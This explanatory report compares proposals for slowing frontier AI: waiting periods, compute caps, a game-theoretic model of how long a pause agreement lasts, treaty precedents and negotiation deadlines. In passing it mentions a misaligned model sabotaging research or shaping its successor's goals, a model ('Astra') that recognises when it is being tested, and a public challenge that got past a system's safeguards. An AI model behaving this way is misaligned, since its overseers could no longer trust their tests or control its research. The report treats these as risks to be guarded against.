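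Westover, writing on the same group's blog in November, thinks safety cases are the wrong tool for now because nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them to say yes, and dangerous projects would continue with their approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others, or block a safe model for so long that an adversary got ahead.

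Even perfect auditors would not be enough if they only blocked dangerous deployments, because thieves could still steal the most dangerous model, or the recipe for it, from a company that never deploys it. Westover wants to slow development first and use the time to build a proper science of risk assessment. Westover disagrees with the August proposal more about the order of the steps than about the goal, since the proposal also described safety cases as the option that needs the most preparation.

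### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei wants federal law to set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After building a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. He also wants risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, and a general principle of pacing.

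Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days and may lengthen the wait over time. It has also moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei says this delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January.

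Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what these measures would achieve.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to one pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this 2-to-3-day estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions from one group's model, so they are best read as rough comparisons between the measures.

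A waiting period delays the second milestone by longer than the first, presumably because delays compound. A model that joins the research late delays its successor, which then has its own waiting period. The estimates for 60 to 90 days are also on the high side, because Lifland assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company could try to avoid the wait by giving its own researchers many small upgrades.

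By these estimates, the proposal would gain at most five months, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. An agency could make up the difference by lengthening the wait. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of nine months, and Westover has suggested six.

Waiting periods work well even when forecasters misjudge how much AI will speed up research. Suppose the newest model makes researchers twice as fast and the model from three months earlier makes them 1.9 times as fast. A company that has to wait three months before using its newest model then does research 5% more slowly. If the newest model makes researchers ten times as fast and the older one only five times, the wait halves the company's research speed. The rule therefore slows a fast takeoff much more than a slow one, and someone who doubts that AI will speed up research has little reason to oppose it. It also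 delays the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has waited. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the delay, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators, who have begun working at Anthropic, could check compliance with the 14-day rule if they can see who used which model for what. They would also need a record of the company's computers. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation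 Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

### Caps on research compute

Such a record would also allow direct limits on research compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log every job on their chips, with its user, its purpose and the chip-hours it takes. The company would then classify the jobs and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Anything that helps make AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also helped safety. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, which would slow its research while letting it sell more.

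Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Arithmetic gives a similar result. Cutting research's share of a company's compute from 64% to 15% reduces its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows 3.55-fold a year, as the compute of leading training systems has, its research compute returns to the old level after about 14 months. It then keeps growing as fast as it would have without the cap, but about 14 months behind.

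Capping the share of compute therefore causes a roughly fixed delay, while capping the amount causes a delay that keeps growing. One of Westover's suggestions is to hold compute spending on AI research to a tenth of what companies spent on all compute at the end of 2026. The compute a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year, so research compute would still grow, but at roughly a quarter of its previous exponential rate. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the growth of time horizons slows in proportion, so a doubling time of four months would eventually become about 15 months. The model ignores research done by AI, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

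A constant compute cap gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, whereas a waiting period has more effect later, when delay is probably more valuable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps to be as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and thought using both would be best if politics allowed it. They considered the choice close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible.

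Governments could adjust a cap on compute when forecasts change, without negotiating a new date. If AI turned out to be further away than expected, for example, they could raise the cap. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard limit on each company's total research compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches it, and a separate limit on single training runs in case someone evades the first two. The hard limit is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually.

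### How much time safety research needs

How strict a speed limit should be depends on what researchers can do with the extra time. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a lot because he considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong with it. In his second essay, he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

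Lifland replies that very small risk requires many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI does much of the safety research. The AI Futures Project does agree that a single year is worth having and estimates that the United States could substantially reduce the risk if it used one wisely. The dispute is mainly about how much danger would remain afterwards. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%:

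| Risk removed by each year of research | Risk after two years | Years until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 40.5% | 37 |

Amodei's year or two would make the risk very small only if research reduces it about as fast as in the first row. Neither he nor Lifland gives a measurement of that speed. The 18,000 security fixes show that extra staff can solve some problems quickly, but weak security is a different problem from misaligned goals. Astra's ability to recognise tests is better evidence about alignment, and it supports Lifland's view, because researchers who can't trust their tests will struggle to show that the risk has fallen at all.

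The answer also determines whether America needs China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slowdown in America would also leave Chinese companies less to copy, so the lead might shrink less than people expect. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is its AI compute, which is nine times China's. If American companies used 15% of their compute for capabilities research and Chinese companies used 64%, the Americans would still have about twice as much research compute, although it would be split among rivals.

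On these figures, the United States could probably slow down by about a year on its own, which would give Amodei the lower end of what he wants. The many years that the AI Futures Project wants would require an international agreement. The group would prefer America to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a long slowdown. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a long slowdown would be dangerous if companies kept accumulating chips while holding back software, because AI could advance about 25 times faster if the deal collapsed after three years.

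## How long an agreement can last

Growing stocks of chips would make the collapse of an agreement more dangerous and could also make it more likely. If two countries stop training better AI but keep building data centres, then the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could overtake the other by resuming training. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long two rivals in that position would still find their agreement worth keeping. He gets 18.9 months in his main example, much less than the pauses that most campaigners have in mind.

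### Why the follower catches up sooner

The example has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, the automated coder, to 1, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, the follower advances at the rate

dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B).

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a and grows at rate γ as the country adds compute. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) reflects how much AI helps researchers, which increases as the AI improves. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader's work. This closes a share δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower pulls ahead. Gan puts δ at 10.6%.

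At first, learning supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it needs longer than six months to close a six-month gap. When own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time divided by the original lead is

(1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the ratio of learning to own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that gets four fifths of its progress from the leader has u = 4, so the formula gives 2.0 and a six-month lead takes 12 months to close. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would close it in six.

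Suppose both countries pause. The gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. He also assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which the follower could do its own research doubles every year. If it secretly resumes work after two years, its own research starts out four times as fast as it would have on the first day of the pause.

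| Month in which the follower secretly resumes | Months until it catches up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The catch-up time sets the response window, which is the time the leader has to notice the breakout and restart its own programme. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret project are fast enough when the agreement begins, but a year later they would discover it only after the follower had overtaken the leader. A treaty with a fixed detection standard can therefore fail even if the inspectors work as well as they did when governments signed it.

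### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

The agreement can survive a shorter window if the two countries pay for better monitoring. To find out how much they would pay, Gan gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks out and its rival does not restart, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the breakout in time, it restarts and both get 1.0.

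Let m be the rate at which monitoring uncovers a breakout, per month, and w the response window in months. A cheat then escapes discovery with probability e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that m × w must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032 a month. With a window of 5.74 months it has to be about 0.067.

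In the example, monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The shortest window they can protect is 0.383 divided by that maximum rate, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that date, but it would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

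The result is sensitive to the quality of the monitoring. The last workable date moves to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after an alarm, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even on the first day. If it costs half as much, cooperation holds to month 31.8 of the planned 36. The pause is then so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the agreement effectively lasts its full term.

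Safety research during a pause can also make the agreement last longer. In Gan's model, the follower can do as much of this research as the leader, and inspectors verify it along with everything else. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%. In the game, that reduction makes cooperating more valuable relative to cheating, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much a year of research improves safety, and in this model the answer also affects whether the pause lasts long enough to do the research.

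Deterrence is a modest standard in this model. At the lowest monitoring rate that makes cheating unprofitable, the probability of catching a breakout in time is only 32%, so a government that miscalculates and cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. To catch 90% of breakouts within a 12-month window, the monitoring rate m would have to be 0.19, more than three times what the two countries are willing to pay for. Few defence ministries would feel secure with a 32% chance of detection, so a real agreement would probably need much cheaper monitoring than Gan's.

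### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls his numbers a scenario, not estimates. The least supported are the values that governments place on each outcome, and he says no evidence guides the two most important ones. Small changes to them can move the last date by months. If the leader expected a race to give it 55% of the control over the future instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

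Other inputs, including the follower's six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, are judgements from the AI Futures Project's worked example of a takeoff. Gan's paper is therefore not an independent check on that group's proposals. The length of the takeoff is also borrowed, but doubling it from 18 months to 36 moves the last date by only about a week.

The growth of compute matters far more. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, which is faster than the 2.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for the world's stock of AI chips. At Epoch AI's rate, with the same catch-up time on the first day, cooperation would last until roughly month 30. If both countries stopped adding compute, the catch-up time would not shrink.

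In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks the agreement on the first day overtakes a leader that pauses for the full 36 months. But once in front, the follower has nobody to learn from, and the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. How soon the follower can overtake therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the country in front could use its AI to attack the other's computers.

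A higher risk of catastrophe can weaken an agreement by making the threat to restart the race less believable. Gan's game uses a 40% risk for the race, but his simulation puts it at 80%. At 80%, a country that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, and its rival knows this, so the threat doesn't deter a breakout. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. An agreement on those terms works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

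The two countries may also be more evenly matched than Gan's leader and follower. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months from the first day, which is too short for any agreement at the standard monitoring cost. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin. America's present advantage in compute would therefore make a pause easier to police, though it also gives America less reason to want one.

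Treaties should not include these dates, but the window gets shorter in every case Gan tries where there is a window to begin with. Governments can slow this shortening by limiting new chips or by improving their monitoring faster than chips accumulate.

### Slowing down while a rival races

The same model gives countries a reason to be wary of slowing down without an agreement. If both countries race, the simulated risk of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80%. Gan also applies several rules to the leader alone while the follower keeps racing.

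| Rule for the leader | Risk if danger ends when the first country finishes | Risk if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Researchers must use an older model | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The second and third rules cut the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. They do badly once the follower is taken into account, because they slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and the world has two very capable AI programmes for longer, one of which follows no rule. The rule about older models resembles the waiting periods that Amodei proposes.

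The right-hand column weakens this finding considerably. The left-hand figures assume that the first country to reach top-expert AI somehow ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening. If it can't, the risk is very high whatever the leader does, and neither rule makes it worse. Even if both countries pause for 24 months, the risk is then 79%, compared with 7% if the leader can end the danger, because the follower eventually resumes with weaker safety research. Anyone who negotiates a pause should therefore also ask what the follower must do after it.

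### Three plans for the end

Gan wrote his paper partly to test the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the scenario, AI keeps improving for six years after a deal in 2029, but more slowly than it otherwise would. The United States and China then pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it towards superintelligence in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

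Kokotajlo set out the principles in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Governments would prohibit a rapid takeoff. Developers would publish what happens in their research data centres, including how they train their models, but keep conversations with customers private. Companies in several countries would be allowed to catch up, so that no single one could dominate. The last principle, that the deal must be reversible, addresses almost exactly the problem in Gan's model. Kokotajlo expects that if a deal broke down, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He wants each side to be able to destroy any data centres the other builds after the deal, either with kill switches or because they are built in exposed places, such as Mongolia for America's and Canada for China's.

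Gan's example doesn't apply directly to Plan A, because his pause begins at the automated coder and Plan A's begins at a much higher level of capability. But a five-year pause is long by his measure. In month 60 of his main example, the follower would catch up in about five weeks, or in a little over three months if compute grew at Epoch AI's slower rate. Plan A would also let others catch up, which would make the rivals more alike and shorten the window further.

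Destroying the new chips would cancel this effect if the deal ended openly. It helps less against a secret breakout, because a government that cheats can use the new chips until somebody notices. Open research should make cheating harder to hide, and Kokotajlo expects a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. A government also has to believe that its rival would really destroy the chips, and accept that the rival could do so by mistake. Plan A does allow the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by 2040.

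Scher and colleagues set no date at all. Their halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest what might count as evidence:

- a field of alignment research with a record, over years, of solving its problems
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
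- a single, globally monitored project to continue development with due caution

They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. They also think it would be easier to end a long halt early than to extend a short one.

They admit that the halt may not last as long as it needs to. A country outside the agreement might build superintelligence, or a member might do so in secret, and leaders who suspected this could abandon the agreement to build it first. They considered scrapping the existing chips, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. This would solve Gan's problem almost completely, but they decided against it to keep today's AI in use.

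The draft agreement would speed up investigations by requiring a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the agreement's executive council. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so it seems that either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The other side would learn something from a refusal, though perhaps not enough to justify restarting a race.

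Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes that an agreement last for a fixed period. In his example, China and the members of NATO would agree to limit the compute that anyone may use to train an AI. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the signatories couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it expire.

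| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Deal from 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 | Open-ended, possibly decades | Five years |
| Who decides that it is safe to continue | Governments, with open research to judge by | Governments, on conditions still to be settled | The signatories, on conditions proposed by a new organisation |
| If safety is still in doubt at the end | The pause can continue | The halt continues | A two-year extension, if the signatories agree to it |

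The last row matters most. A deadlock ends the restraint under Finke's plan but preserves it under the open-ended halt, so Finke's plan is more dangerous if alignment turns out to be hard. Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough to solve alignment, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He is counting on a vast workforce of trustworthy AIs to finish the research in a few years, so Plan A lets AI improve until 2035 before halting further progress.

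In replies to readers of its Plan A announcement, the AI Futures Project calls a much longer shutdown a serious proposal that "might even be better". One reader who had worked on the scenario preferred to let algorithm research continue but heavily restrict the supply of chips, and thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Such a limit would also stop the growth that drives Gan's clock, though better algorithms would make each remaining chip more dangerous.

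### What treaties say about leaving

Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment for precedents. None of them names a condition that would end the whole treaty once met. They either last a set number of years or have no time limit, and they deal mainly with what happens when a country wants to leave. The table also shows what later happened to some of them.

| Treaty | Original term | Notice to withdraw | What happened |
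|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until someone gives notice | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years | 3 months | Members made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
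| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left, but Russia later admitted a violation |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months | Ran to the end of its term in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with up to 5 more | 3 months | Extended in 2021; Russia suspended its part in 2023; now expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

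Finke gives six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's own text requires three.

Countries have withdrawn from treaties that were meant to last indefinitely. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush withdrew the United States because he decided that the treaty stopped it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it, and secret violation is the greatest danger for an AI agreement.

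Arms control treaties usually allow a country to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Finke would keep such a clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to catch up with the members. He recommends four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members that saw an outsider start building could withdraw by the time it finished. In a study he cites, about 28% of 86 international agreements had notice periods of four months or less. He would leave the clause out if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

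The withdrawal clause is useful to a government that acts openly. A government that wants a head start would do better to stay in the agreement and cheat than to give its rival four months' warning. Withdrawal terms can therefore make a treaty easier to accept, but its members still need inspectors to protect them from each other.

### Whether to set an end date

The best argument for an end date is that more countries would sign the agreement. Governments are likely to change their minds about AI more often than about most dangers, and they will hesitate to accept limits they can't get out of. Finke adds that a country which feels trapped is more likely to break the agreement. Countries also can't dispute whether an end date has arrived, while they could dispute whether any other condition for ending the agreement has been met.

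A fixed term also makes governments revisit the question with better information. Finke takes the idea from the Vienna Convention, in which countries committed to research on the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol restricted anything. He thinks AI moves too fast for research to come first, so he would set limits first and decide the conditions for lifting them later, once the signatories have seen how safety research fares under the limits.

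Good conditions are hard to write in advance. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful questions, and none of them got past its defences on all ten. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If a treaty had made passing the first test the condition for raising its limit, the signatories would have raised it while relying on a safeguard that didn't hold. Companies with billions at stake would look for tests of that kind. Opponents of AI might try to prevent a condition from being met, and Finke worries that if a treaty required a period without accidents, someone could cause an accident to keep the limits in force.

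The main weakness of an end date is that it ignores whether AI has become safer. Finke rates a fixed limit low on accuracy for this reason. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse would also spend its last years preparing. If the stock of chips grew 2.3-fold a year, it would be 64 times as large after five years. On Gan's assumption that research speeds up with the square root of compute, a developer that resumed with 64 times the chips would do research eight times as fast as when it stopped, even without help from better AI. The agreement would have delayed the race until a known date and made it faster. To address this, Finke proposes raising the limit in steps, which works only if the signatories are still cooperating when the term ends.

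The limits may not last past a scheduled decision, because everyone who wants them gone knows when it will be made and can save their money and lobbying for that year. Requiring unanimous approval of new conditions would make the limits even easier to end. If the signatories were China and the 32 members of NATO, and each had an independent 98% chance of approving the new conditions, all 33 would approve them only about half the time. Finke suggests that approval by a smaller group of signatories could be enough, though in practice that group would have to include the United States and China.

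Renewal votes sometimes go well. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25 years ended in 1995, its members made it permanent. They had had time to see that it was useful and to build up the inspections behind it, and no industry stood to earn trillions of dollars from its expiry. New START is a less encouraging example, since the United States and Russia extended it only shortly before it would have lapsed, and Russia suspended its participation two years later.

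A treaty could keep the review without expiring. The signatories would meet after five years to decide whether to raise the limit, which would stay in place until they agreed to raise it. Governments would have less freedom than under Finke's plan, but they would still have the withdrawal clause. The meeting could also set how many chips each side may add before the next meeting and how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a breakout, since the detection time that was good enough at the signing would by then be too long.

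## What announced deadlines do

A treaty can require its members to hold a review after five years, but a deadline announced by a campaigner binds nobody. It can still hurry negotiators or alarm voters, and some reactions could make an agreement less likely. Announcing a deadline can therefore be unwise even if the deadline follows from a good forecast.

### Bargaining against the clock

People who bargain under a time limit often settle at the last moment. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker, documented this in laboratory games where two anonymous players had a few minutes to divide 100 lottery tickets by exchanging typed messages. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, and players who failed to agree in time got nothing. When the players' prizes differed, more than one division could look fair. If one player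 could win $20 and the other $5, they could split the tickets equally, or give 80 to the player with the smaller prize so that each could expect to win $4 on average. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds.

Holding out makes sense if the other side might give in first and both sides know when time will run out. With AI, nobody knows when that will be. Suppose the last useful month for an agreement is equally likely to be any month of 2028 or 2029. Negotiators who knew the month could bargain until it came, but if they have to guess and aim for December 2028, there is a 46% chance that the last useful month will already have passed.

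It is less clear whether time pressure produces more agreements. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) combined the results of earlier studies and found that negotiators under high pressure conceded more and agreed more often. But pressure changed their strategies less when the talks were complex, and its effects were weaker when the opponent was inflexible. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2019) found instead that pairs under more pressure reached agreement less often, especially if their first proposals were far apart. American and Chinese negotiators are discussing a complex subject and their starting positions are far apart, so the average from the older studies probably overstates how much a deadline would help them agree.

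A deadline works best if missing it has a definite consequence. When the owners of America's National Basketball Association teams locked out their players in 1998, the two sides argued for six months and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The owners then announced that they would cancel the rest of the season unless the two sides reached a deal by 7 January 1999. The players agreed on 6 January, on terms that strongly favoured the owners. The Program on Negotiation's *Famous Negotiations Cases* points out that the date meant little in itself and worked because the owners had publicly committed to it.

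Campaigners for an AI agreement have nothing they can cancel if a deadline passes. A mediator in the talks between Yasser Arafat and Benjamin Netanyahu writes for the Washington Institute that mediators often set deadlines because leaders naturally put off decisions that will bring them criticism. The mediator adds that a deadline has to be real to be credible. Governments could make an AI deadline real by attaching a consequence to it, such as the end of a temporary joint pause. Carrying out that threat would be harmful, because both countries would then be racing again.

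The *Famous Negotiations Cases* article also describes research in which Don Moore asked people to predict how a deadline would affect a negotiation. Even experienced negotiators expected a shared deadline to hurt them, though it puts the other side under the same pressure. The article recommends revealing a final deadline, because an opponent who knows about it has less to gain from stalling. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports that disclosure helped negotiators whether or not they had a good alternative to a deal.

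*Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines* (Gino and Moore, 2008) also supported disclosure, but its evidence needs care. Moore has since stated that Francesca Gino collected and analysed the data, and Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding misconduct in other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. Moore had already written about the benefits of disclosure without her in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (2004). In a later experiment, *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, correcting people's mistaken view of deadlines did not change how often they reached a deal or the price they agreed.

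Moore's reasoning also requires that the deadline put pressure on both sides. The arrival of dangerous AI does this if both governments think the AI could kill their own people. If they think it will give victory to whoever builds it first, even a date they both accept puts pressure mainly on the country that is behind, because the country that is ahead can wait.

### Agreements reached in a hurry

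The best comparison with real diplomacy is *Time to Agree* (Pinfari 2010), a doctoral thesis on 68 rounds of negotiation in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. In 15 of them, someone used a deadline directly to force a result. Another 14 took place as an election approached, and 39 took place at summits hosted by a third country, which also create some time pressure.

Pinfari scored each round from 0 to 1 on time pressure, how much the agreement covered and how long it lasted. He then looked for combinations of conditions that regularly accompanied each outcome. High time pressure went with broad agreements when the war had reached a stalemate that hurt both sides. But durable agreements went with low time pressure combined with low levels of violence. These two combinations scored 0.79 and 0.80, where 1 would mean that a combination always accompanied its outcome. Pinfari calls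 the results "not particularly significant", though acceptable by the standards of his method.

Another reason for caution is that mediators tend to impose deadlines on talks that are already stuck. Agreements between such stubborn enemies might have collapsed sooner even without a deadline. Pinfari controlled for the intensity of the conflict and the number of issues in dispute, but a sample of 68 is too small to separate all these influences.

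Pinfari's case studies suggest how rushing could harm peace talks. In the war on Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, New Zealand's mediators refused to set deadlines. The rebel factions had time to agree among themselves before the official talks, so fewer of them had reason to reject the result. By contrast, the Dayton talks on Bosnia in 1995 and the Camp David talks between Israelis and Palestinians in 2000 ended in days of extreme pressure, but only Dayton produced a settlement. Pinfari concludes that pressure works in such talks only when mediators apply it to a limited deadlock.

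The 1963 test ban fits his conclusion, since its negotiators finished quickly once they had dropped the dispute over underground tests. A deadline could help two governments that have agreed on a training limit but still disagree about the number of inspections. It would help governments much less if they hadn't decided whether they want a limit.

In one psychology experiment that Pinfari describes, people negotiating for a larger group became more competitive under time pressure, presumably because they had to answer to that group. In another, from 1964, groups with a time limit agreed more readily at first but were less satisfied with the decision and less willing to accept it. Members who had no chance to speak resented the outcome. An AI treaty would need the support of legislatures, companies and countries that make chips, and any of them could undo a text that a few officials had rushed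 through.

### When the date passes

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reported that global warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. News headlines reported this as twelve years to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to the early end of that range, 2030, though the late end was 34 years away.

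The mistake was to treat 2030, when the world might reach 1.5°C, as a point after which action would be useless. A cautious planner might well prepare for the early end of the range. When the IPCC calls a range "likely", it means at least a 66% chance, which leaves perhaps a one in six chance of reaching 1.5°C before 2030. The year also had a second and better basis, because the report found that the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 to stay near 1.5°C.

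Asayama and colleagues make four main objections to such deadlines:

- Politicians may extend the deadline instead of meeting it, for instance by letting temperatures exceed the limit for a while and promising to bring them down later.
- They may adopt policies that only hit the target, and neglect whether these are fair or can last.
- People may stop believing climate scientists if the date passes without a disaster.
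- The alarm mostly reaches those who are already worried, and may put off everyone else.

Each has a close parallel in AI. A government that wants to claim success by the end of 2026 can count a UN resolution as the promised agreement, and one that wants more time can redefine superintelligence. But Asayama and colleagues rely largely on argument and offer no surveys of trust before and after a missed date. Their prediction that a missed deadline would make people distrust later warnings is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

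Asayama and colleagues concede that the sense of urgency may have helped the youth climate movement grow. The deadline didn't start the movement, since Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC report appeared. Defenders of the deadline could also point to its possible influence on policy. Britain's parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019, and in June the country made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal requirement, after the government had asked its advisers to reconsider the old target in light of the report. It is hard to say how much the deadline contributed to these decisions. In *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, a reply to Asayama and colleagues, Dierickx (2019) points out that protest movements and climate negotiations were already organised around a temperature target, and he sees no reason to turn against that target.

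In 2017 prominent climate scientists and policymakers set a deadline of 2020 in a *Nature* essay called "Three years to safeguard our climate". They warned that the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020 or even stayed level. As the three years ran out, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what was supposed to happen next. Emissions fell that year because of the pandemic, then rose to new records. In 2024 the world had its first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. The warning now looks fairly accurate, but governments have kept negotiating.

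Climate negotiators can keep negotiating after a missed target because climate damage is mostly gradual. A world that misses 1.5°C still has good reason to stop at 1.7°C. Some AI dangers are gradual too, such as cyberattacks by increasingly capable agents, and a late agreement would still help with those. But if people permanently lose control of AI, there may be nothing left to negotiate. AI campaigners therefore have a better reason than climate campaigners to warn of a point of no return, though they know much less about when it would come.

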